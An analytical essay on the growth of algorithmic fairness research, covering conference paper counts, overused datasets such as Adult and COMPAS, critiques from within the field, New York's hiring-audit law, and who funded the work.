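| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers | 489 | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| All papers at the six conferences | 5,417 | 6,253 | 6,646 | 8,580 | 11,738 | 15,945 |
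| Approximate share | 9.0% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 9.5% |

The share of papers on responsible AI rose slightly until 2023 and then lost most of that gain. These shares include FAccT and AIES, where most papers qualify, so they are higher than the 8% or so that Stanford HAI reports for the general conferences. In 2025 the four general conferences had similar shares, from 7.6% at ICLR to 8.0% at AAAI.

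Stanford HAI counted about 210 papers on fairness and bias in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 462 in 2025. Research on security and safety also nearly doubled in 2024, and by 2025 it was the largest subtopic, with 641 papers. A paper can belong to more than one of the four subtopics, so the subtopic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, although there were only 1,521 papers.

Keyword searches are an imprecise way to count fairness papers because the keywords have other meanings. In machine learning, "bias" can mean prejudice or a systematic statistical error, and a paper on "fairness" may be about dividing network bandwidth among computers. These miscounts would matter less for measuring growth if they stayed constant, but authors' vocabulary changes with fashion.

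Some of the year-to-year changes are hard to believe. The share at AAAI fell from about 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, though the conference's focus had not obviously changed. The changes by country are even harder to believe. Stanford HAI credited the United States with 788 responsible AI papers and China with 322 in 2024, but the United States with 394 and China with 812 in 2025.

Stanford HAI calls this reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall, and mentions no change of method alongside the figures. China's output at these conferences may well have risen quickly, but it is hard to see why American output would halve in a year when the total grew by 19%. If the two countries' labels were swapped in one of the years, the true figures would be an unremarkable 788 and then 812 for the United States, and 322 and then 394 for China. A new rule for papers with authors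 in several countries might also have contributed. Neither explanation is confirmed. The problem need not affect the worldwide totals, but the national figures for these two years are a poor basis for conclusions about where the research is moving.

### Sorting 69,290 papers with a language model

Silva and Oduro wanted to find out how published research treats harm to Black people, and needed to identify papers on AI ethics and AI safety to compare the two. They avoided keywords because the same word can mean very different things. After discarding 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290. Three-quarters came from the four general machine learning conferences, and only 2.5% from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO.

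A DeepSeek language model then assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. The researchers instructed it to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, because a later stage could remove papers but not recover any that the model had dropped. The model placed 5,202 papers in ethics.

In the second stage, a related model processed those papers again with longer instructions and classified the ethical concern in each as a side note, one of the paper's main goals, or its primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in the first category and kept 4,226 ethics papers. This step would exclude a paper on training image classifiers that mentions fairness in a closing sentence, though a keyword search might count it.

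On this measure, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. About 42% of the papers over the whole period concern fairness and discrimination, and 23% privacy and surveillance. The fairness share stayed near 40% throughout, which implies roughly 130 fairness papers in 2020 and 490 in 2025. Stanford HAI used a keyword search at a somewhat different set of conferences and found 462 papers on fairness and bias in 2025. The two counts are close partly by luck, but methods this different could easily have disagreed by a factor of two.

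As one of several checks on their labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of papers to a second language model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed on whether the concern was central enough 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass that test, so the models would agree fairly often by chance.

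One of the researchers then judged the 131 cases where the models gave different answers, and agreed with the main model in 96. The main model did worst on the first stage, where the researcher preferred the other model's answer in 18 of 30 such cases. The main model should have dropped all 18 papers, which included some about statistical bias and some on game theory that used fairness only as a motivating example, but the second stage is meant to remove papers like these.

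The best check on the ethics figures is a comparison with another study, *Mind the Gap!*, for which Roytburg and Miller had sorted many of the same papers using their own definitions and a model from Google. Silva and Oduro's first stage classed as ethics 81% of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, so people who study the field seem to have a fairly stable idea of what an ethics paper is. The two studies agree much less about safety, which they define differently.

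The total for any single year could be substantially wrong. The models classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, one person reviewed the disagreements, and nobody looked for papers that both models had misclassified in the same way. The count also leaves out workshops, journals and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish new tests for bias. The growth rate is more reliable. The number of papers passing the first stage followed the same trend as the number passing both, so the strictness of the second stage did not create it.

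### How much of the growth was the discipline's own

The number of ethics papers is the number of papers that conferences accept multiplied by the share that concern ethics. Its growth therefore splits into two factors:

growth in ethics papers = growth of the conferences × growth in share

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers at the ten conferences grew 3.8-fold. This growth combines a 2.9-fold rise in the total number of papers, from 6,946 to 20,160, with a 1.3-fold rise in the share about ethics, from 4.6% to 6.0%.

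If the share had stayed at 4.6%, the conferences would have accepted about 923 ethics papers in 2025. So of the increase of 895 papers since 2020, about 605 came from the conferences' expansion and about 290 from the rise in share. The rise in share explains even less of the growth in the AI Index's data. Responsible AI papers grew 3.1-fold over those five years, while the six conferences grew 2.9-fold, so the share rose by only about 6%.

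Keeping a steady share was still an achievement for ethics research. Machine learning almost tripled in size, largely because of interest in language models, and the newcomers could have ignored fairness. Ethics evidently grew at the same rate, perhaps because chatbots and image generators gave researchers new kinds of bias to study just as the older work on risk scores was becoming familiar.

About two-thirds of the AI ethics papers that Silva and Oduro identified appeared at mainstream conferences, and the share at the three specialist conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. The number of papers at the specialist conferences grew 3.3-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 138 to 459, only slightly faster than at all ten conferences combined.

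Ethics papers also seem to have become a larger share of the papers at mainstream venues. In 2025, these venues published 836 ethics papers, or 4.2% of their total. If ethics papers made up the same proportion of papers at the specialist conferences in 2020 as in 2025, about 205 of the 318 ethics papers published in 2020 appeared at mainstream venues, or roughly 3% of the papers there. The true share could not have been much lower, because the three specialist conferences published only 138 papers that year.

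Mainstream venues publish a different mix of work, however. Nearly half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, a subject that already had its own mathematics and specialists. A rise in ethics papers at those conferences is therefore weaker evidence of growth in fairness research than a similar rise at FAccT would be.

### When growth was steepest

Both series begin after fairness research had taken off, so dating its steepest growth requires other evidence. Chouldechova and Roth describe the subject as still a niche in 2016. According to Silva and Oduro's figures, fairness made up about 1.8% of papers at ten conferences in 2020 and about 2.4% in 2025. The share therefore grew from almost nothing to 1.8% in about four years, then rose only 0.6 points in the next five.

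The early FAccT figures also suggest that growth was slowing by 2021. Submissions grew by a factor of about 2.4 in 2019, 1.8 in 2020 and 1.1 in 2021. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) shows a similar pattern, with totals of 71, 166, 244 and 302 for the conferences from 2018 to 2021. The chart's title refers to accepted submissions, but the accompanying text refers to authors, which would better fit a conference with 82 papers in 2021. If the totals are authors, their number more than doubled in 2019, rose by about half in 2020 and by a quarter in 2021.

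FAccT's early growth exaggerates the growth of the research. A new conference nearly always grows fast in percentage terms because it starts small, and FAccT also published papers that researchers would previously have sent to workshops, law reviews or general conferences, or not written up at all. The AI Index series has less of this problem, since most of the papers searched for it come from established conferences. The series also rose fastest at the start, by 49% in 2020, 32% in 2021 and 8% in 2022.

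Stanford HAI's summaries give different dates for the rise. The *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) says research on fairness and transparency has "exploded since 2014" and mentions a fivefold increase at ethics-related conferences. The *2022 AI Index* (2022) says the fivefold increase took place over the past four years. The later date makes more sense, because FAccT and AIES did not exist before 2018. FAccT alone grew from 17 papers in 2018 to 82 in 2021, nearly a fivefold rise, so the statistic may mostly reflect one young conference becoming established.

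Evidence from the mainstream venues for those years is weaker. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index* reports that NeurIPS papers on interpretability, causation, fairness, bias and privacy had increased steadily in recent years. This suggests that fairness research grew gradually over several years, but most of those topics are not fairness, and NeurIPS itself was expanding.

Fairness research most likely grew very fast from a tiny base after 2016 and became a normal part of machine learning by about 2021, growing at roughly the same pace as the rest of the field. The turning point is uncertain by a year or two. Conferences publish work that began many months earlier, so researchers probably decided to take up the subject between 2016 and 2019.

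### Papers that cost less to write

Language models have made papers easier to produce, so the number of papers is a less reliable measure of the amount of research. In 2026, some FAccT reviewers suspected that authors had used language models to write text without disclosing it. ACM's rules at the submission deadline banned using models to write text but allowed using them, with attribution, to edit grammar and style or to summarise. Reviewers ended up enforcing this policy instead of assessing the research, which the conference's chairs call "a difficult and unpleasant role".

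The chairs do not estimate how many papers were affected, so nobody can say how much of the 21% rise in submissions came from writing becoming easier. Using AI to help with writing is also common among careful researchers. Silva and Oduro disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find related work and to proofread and revise their own draft.

Shares should remain more reliable than counts. If authors in every area write 20% more papers with the same effort, the number of fairness papers rises by 20% but their share does not change. Comparing shares would become unreliable only if the tools helped some subjects more than others. That could happen, since a model can run a standard benchmark and describe the results much more easily than it can interview people whom a welfare agency has refused. Fairness research as a whole might then keep its share while its balance shifted towards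 the work that is easiest to automate.

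## Which questions fairness researchers favoured, and why

Fairness researchers have mostly asked whether a classifier's results differ between groups in a fixed set of records. They have written much less about what happens once people act on those results, or about who can force an institution to change them, partly because a problem with a formula, a free dataset and a score is quicker to turn into a paper. People within the field criticised this imbalance early, and the range of topics at FAccT has widened since then. There is still little evidence that the research changed decisions in practice.

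### What FAccT published in its first four years

Laufer and colleagues collected the 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length and the rest abstracts. Two of the researchers read the papers and labelled each with every topic that applied. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, accountability and transparency in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%.

Most fairness papers concerned differences in outcomes between social groups. Few dealt with fair procedure, such as whether a defendant can see and contest the evidence behind a score. Researchers who wrote about accountability mainly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, which organisations would apply to themselves, and wrote very little about regulation or its enforcement. The long-term category included feedback loops and people who change their behaviour to suit an algorithm, but its most common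 subject was trust and disinformation. Work on the effects of automated decisions over time therefore probably made up well under 17% of the total.

Hand-labelling depends on the judgment of the people doing it, so Laufer and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. They ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, on the full-length papers. Four of its 22 topics were about fairness, and one of those four was full of words like "optimal", "cost" and "constraint". They also looked for clusters of papers that cite one another. One of the largest clusters combined fairness with machine learning, and its most-cited paper introduced equalized odds.

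FAccT's organisers had tried to attract lawyers and social scientists, but 61% of the papers were technical and only about 10% were in law. The mainstream venues made no such effort, so their papers probably concentrated even more on group statistics.

The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Respondents rated developing new algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit, but clearly lower for benefit to society and priority for future work. With a response rate of 6.5%, the survey can't show what the whole field thought. The respondents were also politically similar. Of the 54 who described their views, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Still, it is odd that they rated this work highly as research but doubted that it should be a priority. The way conferences choose papers may help explain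 this.

### Three overused datasets

Of the 224 FAccT papers, 75 used a ready-made dataset and only 23 used original data. Fourteen of the 75 used the Adult Income dataset, 13 used COMPAS and eight used German Credit.

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found that the same three datasets were the most used in a much larger sample of papers. They searched seven conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to mid-2021 for titles with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity", and removed papers that used the words in another sense. The remaining 558 articles used 226 datasets, of which more than 100 appeared in only one article each and a few appeared in dozens.

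| Dataset | Articles using it | What it records | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | Americans surveyed in 1994, and whether they earned over $50,000 | Old; little use for the prediction; results depend on the cut-off |
| COMPAS | 81 | Defendants scored in one Florida county, and their later arrests | Arrests stand in for crimes; errors in processing |
| German Credit | 35 | People who received loans from a German bank in 1973–75, and whether they paid on time | Very old; sex cannot be recovered |

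Fabris and colleagues think these datasets became standard because early and influential work had used them. The datasets also have some merits, since all three come from real human affairs, record legally protected characteristics, and contain groups with different base rates. The different base rates are convenient for researchers because they make fairness criteria conflict, so almost any new method will produce a trade-off to report.

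The German Credit dataset stores sex and marital status in a single variable, and one of its codes covers single men as well as married, separated or divorced women. The original documentation wrongly suggested that each code applied to only one sex, so anyone who relied on it to compare men with women was comparing two mixed groups. A corrected version of the dataset came out in 2019 with a detailed report, but researchers kept publishing comparisons by sex for years.

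Adult's main problem, its income threshold, took longer to find. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, estimate that more than 300 fairness papers had used the dataset, always to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, and the threshold exceeded the incomes of 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that always guessed "below" would be right for roughly nine in ten women.

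This makes Adult an unusual dataset for studying bias. A standard model is 85% accurate on the dataset as a whole, 91% accurate for Black people and 93% accurate for women, whereas models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. To test how much the cut-off mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data from the original survey with exact incomes and moved the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to $70,000. At each step they tried three ways of equalising the rate of positive predictions between groups, such as men and women: changing the data, changing the training, and adjusting the finished predictions. All three lost much more accuracy when the cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Anyone who concluded from Adult that fairness requires little loss of accuracy may have been measuring the effect of the $50,000 cut-off that the dataset's creators chose in the 1990s.

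COMPAS at least concerns a real decision, but *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists many reasons not to treat it as a general test of fairness. The two-year follow-up continues after some defendants' cases have closed, when a score meant for the period before trial no longer applies. Past arrests also mean different things for different defendants. The paper quotes a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man with three was "really bad news".

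The files also contain a plain mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's processing kept too many reoffenders in the data, so reoffending rates calculated from the files are too high. Researchers had been using the files for three years by then, apparently without checking them closely.

Unfamiliarity with courts led to stranger errors. In machine learning, the "positive" class is the one labelled 1, which in this data means high-risk. Equal opportunity, the weaker form of equalized odds, is meant to protect people who deserve the good outcome. While reviewing for leading conferences, one of Bao's co-authors several times saw manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the good outcome because it was the positive one. A method built on that assumption would give reoffenders in both groups an equal chance of a high-risk label but do nothing for people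 the tool had wrongly flagged.

### How conferences select problems

The flaws were public by 2021, yet researchers kept using the data. Bao and colleagues blame the way machine learning conferences work. Authors sometimes add an experiment when they answer reviewers, and they have less than a week to do it. In that time they can download a free file that lists people by race and sex, but they can't get court records, which may require years of building relationships with officials. After a well-known paper has used a dataset, other authors repeat the experiment so that readers can compare results. Reviewers soon expect to see that experiment, and leaving it out becomes "a dangerous gamble".

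A later paper, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), improved a published method for trading off fairness criteria. It accepted Bao and colleagues' objections to COMPAS but still reported results on the dataset, because the earlier method had used it and readers would want a comparison. It also warned that the data had no reliable ground truth. Each of these choices is reasonable for the researchers making it, but together they keep the dataset in use. As recently as October 2025, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* used COMPAS as its real-world case study.

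Better datasets than Adult are available. Ding and colleagues built five new prediction tasks from census surveys, covering every American state over five years. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) collects 44 datasets, with notes on how to use each one. But a researcher who replaces Adult with data from either collection still asks the same kind of question, which is whether predictions about the people in a table differ by group.

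The same pressures probably affect which questions researchers ask. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but police made 60 arrests in one last year and 40 in the other. If police now send patrols in proportion to past arrests, and make arrests in proportion to patrols, arrests will split 60 to 40 every year. A program that predicts arrests from these records will look accurate, and nobody can tell from the records alone that crime is equal. To detect the loop, a researcher would need to know where the patrols went and have a measure of crime that doesn't depend on arrests, and no free dataset includes both.

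Research on institutions takes even longer. Researchers have to interview people, obtain records and read the law to learn whether judges follow a risk score or whether a regulator ever penalises a company. A student who needs to publish quickly therefore has good reason to work on another adjustment to a classifier instead.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based mainly on people's experience of writing and reviewing papers. Bao and colleagues don't compare acceptance rates for different kinds of fairness research, which would be a more direct test. The heavy use of three datasets fits their account, and so does the survey in which FAccT members admired algorithmic work more than they wanted to prioritise it.

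Other causes must have contributed. Discrimination law and the COMPAS dispute had both pointed researchers towards comparisons between groups. The backgrounds of the people who submitted papers mattered too, since FAccT published mostly technical work even though it had reviewers from several disciplines from the start. Companies also funded some of the research, and several survey respondents worried about the companies' influence on which questions researchers asked.

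Fairness between groups was a good subject for a large share of the papers, so the distortion is smaller than readers might infer from the 69% figure. The more serious problem is that so many researchers used the same few tabular datasets, examined fairness at a single point in time, and did not study what happened after the prediction.

### What critics within the field said

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), presented at the second conference that January, argued that the trouble came from abstraction, a basic habit of computer science. To manage complexity, programmers describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. In fairness research the component is usually the predictor, so the police, judges and defendants are left out. Several of the critics were computer scientists themselves.

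Selbst and colleagues name five mistakes that follow. The *framing trap* is checking the predictor alone when fairness depends on the whole system around it. The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. The *formalism trap* is assuming that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of those who use it. The *solutionism trap* is never considering that the best remedy might not involve technology.

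The evidence for the framing trap is good. A test for equal error rates would not detect how judges and officials use risk scores. Bao and colleagues report that most places let judges depart from a score and many judges do so. Some studies suggest judges override scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though it isn't clear how this affects the gap in detention. Officials also choose what should follow from each score. According to one study, the predicted chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" person ranges from 10% with one tool to 42% with another. The guidelines for a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, advise against using it to recommend detention, but when Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015, the county recommended detention for everyone with the highest score.

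*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 35 people who build commercial products, from 25 teams at ten large companies, and a survey of 267 more. Fairness researchers usually treated the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, while most of the interviewees saw data collection as the best place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said the team had collected more data, the most common approach.

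An engineer who worked on automated essay marking said that to score African American students fairly, the system needed to learn from essays by African American students who had done well, but the company had very few. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from without paying someone to mark them all, and a constraint on error rates doesn't help with that choice.

Some teams couldn't use the published methods at all. Companies that sell software to American schools are usually not allowed to collect individual pupils' race, which they would need to calculate equalized odds across racial groups. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had already attracted bad publicity, so the interviewees probably cared about fairness more than most of their coworkers. This makes the mismatch with research more striking, because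 these were the people most likely to want the methods.

Critics also object that fairness research mostly describes people in Western countries. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of the papers, all the people in the data came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. Nearly all the variety in countries came from researchers who had run their own interviews or surveys. The overused datasets account for much of the imbalance, since Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time a paper used it.

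Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, reached a similar conclusion from 139 papers at FAccT and AIES that used a formal definition of fairness. About 73% of the datasets and 78% of the authors' affiliations were American. Most papers divided people into two categories, such as Black and white or female and male, and about 90% never defined the categories. When a dataset included a third gender category, researchers generally excluded the people in it. An Indian lender could apply the resulting methods, but they would be based on American categories and would not address caste.

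For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 papers from FAccT and AIES to see how much attention researchers paid to the people whom automated systems harm. About 40% of the papers did not mention unequal effects on anyone, another 31% mentioned them only in passing, and 9% made them their main subject. Among papers that named affected groups, 102 mentioned race and 89 gender, but only five mentioned disability.

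These figures partly reflect a demanding view of what ethics research should do. A theorem about error rates can help defendants without mentioning any particular group, but it would score low under Birhane and colleagues' scheme. They also classed one project as inadequate because it gave too little thought to racism in the institutions involved. The project predicted rearrests in Los Angeles in order to offer people social services, and other researchers might consider it one of the more practical papers in the sample. Their criticism of work on COMPAS is harder to dismiss. In many papers, researchers cited the ProPublica investigation and then tried to make the scores fairer without asking why police arrest some people more often or whether a better score would leave those people better off.

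### Replies and signs of change

The incompatibility result is a strong defence of formal work. It showed that a court has to choose between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. Interviews with judges and defendants could not have established this, though they might be valuable for making the choice.

Some of the best criticism also came from mathematically minded researchers. Ding and colleagues exposed the weakness of the Adult dataset by repeatedly running the field's standard methods with different cut-offs. Moritz Hardt, a member of that team, had helped to invent equalized odds five years earlier. Jon Kleinberg, who had helped to prove the incompatibility result, was among the researchers who documented FAccT's narrow focus. People who had set the early agenda were soon working to correct it, and their reputations probably made the criticism easier for other theorists to accept.

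Some members thought the correction had gone too far. One respondent to the FAccT survey asked whether the community wanted to do things or to complain about them, and another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Others said the conference gave too much weight to technical results. These two groups will struggle to agree on what makes a good paper, and respondents did rate the conference's peer review lower than its success in exposing them to other disciplines.

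The range of topics had begun to widen by 2021. Laufer and colleagues found that accountability had become more prominent every year, and that papers on law, ethics and social science had increased. Birhane and colleagues found a similar change across FAccT and AIES. The share of papers that ignored unequal effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that discussed them in some depth rose from 12% to 37%.

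The 2026 conference classified its 325 accepted papers by main focus. ACM FAccT gives the totals:

| Focus area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

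Nearly a quarter of the papers deal with how people experience automated systems, and only a tenth are mainly about building or deploying them. This looks very different from a conference dominated by fairness metrics, but the categories are new, so we can't compare them directly with the labels for 2018 to 2021. A paper in any of the six areas might concern group fairness, and "evaluation" could include a new kind of audit or another comparison of error rates.

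Law is the easiest area to compare, and its share of papers appears to have changed little. About 10% of the early papers were in law, and 9% of the 2026 papers are mainly about law and policy. The new system allows only one main area per paper, which would lower the 2026 figure somewhat. The number of papers has grown much more than the share, from about 22 on law in the first four years combined to 30 on law and policy in 2026 alone. That may be enough to sustain a group of specialists, even if the conference as a whole hasn't turned towards regulation.

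Outside FAccT, the early focus on technical methods has lasted longer. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies. Most proposed methods and algorithms, although software engineering researchers might be expected to care about how organisations build and run their systems. The studies concentrated on group fairness and on adjusting a model's finished output, and paid less attention to the causes of bias or to the early stages of a project. Researchers who came to fairness after FAccT had broadened seem to have started from much the same questions as the first generation.

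### Whether the research changed practice

Broward County kept using COMPAS without changes. That is only one county, but broader evidence isn't much more encouraging. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated the studies they reviewed on a scale of technology readiness, from a basic idea to a system that works in normal use. Most were at a low or middle level, and few involved companies. Their search required the words "software" and "fairness", so it would have missed methods that companies adopted under other names or never published.

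In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees' teams had no metric for tracking progress on fairness, and they often learned of serious problems from customers' complaints or the news. These answers date from the field's early years, and large companies may have improved since. They suggest one way research could have had an effect without anyone adopting its algorithms. An outside audit such as *Gender Shades* could embarrass a company into collecting better data, the remedy product teams already preferred.

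New York City tried to make audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since the 1970s, so the city did not need recent fairness research to choose its measure. Employers must publish a low ratio, but the law doesn't require them to do anything else about it.

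For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as an automated decision tool, so an outsider can't tell whether those that posted nothing were exempt or breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

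The ratio was easy to calculate, but the city had no reliable way to find out who was required to provide an audit. When the city passed the law in 2021, FAccT researchers had published very little that could have helped with enforcement.

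## Who paid for fairness research, and who pays for alignment research

Researchers took up fairness before anyone offered large grants for it. Salaries and general research grants paid for the first papers. A group of foundations and technology investors set up a fund in 2017, and the US government and Amazon began a joint programme in 2019. Alignment research already had dedicated donors when very few academics worked on it, and it still relies on a small number of philanthropists, governments and AI companies.

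### Salaries first, then grants

Company laboratories employed several of the researchers behind the best-known early results. Cynthia Dwork was at Microsoft Research when her group published its definition of fairness in 2011. Moritz Hardt was at IBM then, and at Google when he helped invent equalized odds in 2016. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* reported the error rates of Microsoft's own product.

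The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, also paid for some early work. Henry Kautz, who ran its AI division, said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that the agency had funded fairness research "for some time". The total is hard to establish because the grants had no common label.

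The first big fund came in January 2017, eight months after ProPublica's COMPAS story. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Most of the money came from technology fortunes. LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman committed $10 million, and so did Omidyar Network, the investment company of eBay's founder, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech billionaires create $27m research fund to protect humanity from harmful AI*.

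MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* lists the first grants, from mid-2017. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab together received $5.9 million, and seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. One of these, FAT/ML, was to host a research conference on technical approaches to fairness, accountability and transparency. The first FAT* conference opened about seven months later, so this grant probably helped pay for it. The fund also supported work on self-driving cars and the quality of news, so only part of its $27 million can have gone to fairness.

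Other foundations gave smaller amounts, often to organisations outside universities. In December 2021, the Ford and MacArthur foundations and three other donors provided $3.7 million to start the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google.

### The NSF programme with Amazon

The largest programme devoted to fairness itself was a partnership between NSF and Amazon. Kautz said each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years. NSF made the first 21 grants in two rounds, in 2020 and early 2021. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* describes 13 more in 2022, worth up to $9.5 million.

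Adding up the public award records gives too low a total. Nine of the first eleven projects on Amazon Science's list have amounts below $600,000, the minimum budget NSF had set for that round. Those amounts probably exclude Amazon's share, since NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the agency's published budgets leave it out.

This money arrived too late to explain the early growth in papers. Submissions to FAccT had already roughly quadrupled by the 2020 conference, and they were written before NSF had made any awards under the programme. The 2017 fund is a less clear case, because it came after the impossibility theorems and equalized odds but before the first conference and most of the growth. Foundations may therefore have helped a small group of researchers to organise, while the larger government grants supported a subject that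 was already established.

The programme also adopted questions that researchers had already chosen. One topic suggested in the NSF's 2019 call for proposals was proving that certain fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent, which Kleinberg's team and Chouldechova had done three years earlier. The call's list of technical contributions also included better interfaces and ways to detect bias in systems already running, but nothing on regulation or its enforcement. The call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects. It required the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and every project to "show computational innovation".

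By 2022 the awards were more varied. Researchers at the University of Iowa took on a familiar kind of problem, proposing fairness constraints that would work at any cut-off. A team at Bowling Green State University planned to explain risk scores to young people in juvenile courts and test whether the explanations helped them. A University of Maryland team planned to study who finishes graduate school as well as who gets in, which requires following the effects of a decision over time. Harvard researchers asked whether equalizing statistics across groups might harm the groups this is supposed to protect, and planned to apply their work to refugee resettlement. These projects addressed some of the gaps critics had identified, although they still had to qualify as computer science.

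### Who paid for FAccT

*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) includes the conference's budget for 2022. FAccT spent $786,500 that year, and sponsors covered $365,000 of it, or 46%. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship money and foundations the rest, with none from government agencies. Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation started by eBay's founder, gave $75,000 each.

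Registration fees covered less than a quarter of the conference's costs. The largest expense was $190,000 for travel and accessibility grants, so without sponsors the conference would have had trouble helping the people who could least afford to attend.

FAccT's rules prevent sponsors from choosing papers or speakers, or deciding how the conference spends their money. Under FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, a $75,000 sponsor gets its logo displayed, up to eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them, which are useful for recruiting. Barocas and Hildebrandt warned that sponsorship could steer careers, among other risks, and suggested offering the contact database to universities, governments and civil society groups as well.

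The conference's steering committee sometimes turns down sponsorship, and in 2022 it rejected Google and Meta. But 18 of the 72 members listed in the review had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, a conflict of interest the review acknowledges. The review recommends that members not vote on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on that sponsor's direct competitors.

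### Did company money change the research?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked whether each tenure-track research professor in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They counted any professor who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020 as working on the subject.

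| Professors | Funding known | Ever funded by these companies | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 52% | 118 |
| Working on AI | 83 | 58% | 52 |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 33 | 58% | 16 |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, they found that 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie to the companies. They conclude that the companies can influence what these academics work on.

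The data do not test that conclusion. The study counts a small award from ten years ago the same as a large current grant, and it does not compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors. Ethics researchers were also no more likely to have received company money than other AI researchers at the same universities, so the 58% reflects AI research at elite departments more than anything particular to ethics. Corporate ties were common elsewhere too. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* cites an analysis of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018–19, nearly 80% of which had a corporate author or funder.

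Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who want money will adapt their proposals to a funder's view of the subject, and that companies prefer to see social problems as technical ones. They do not accuse the companies of deliberate manipulation. They also found that all but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was about financial services and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

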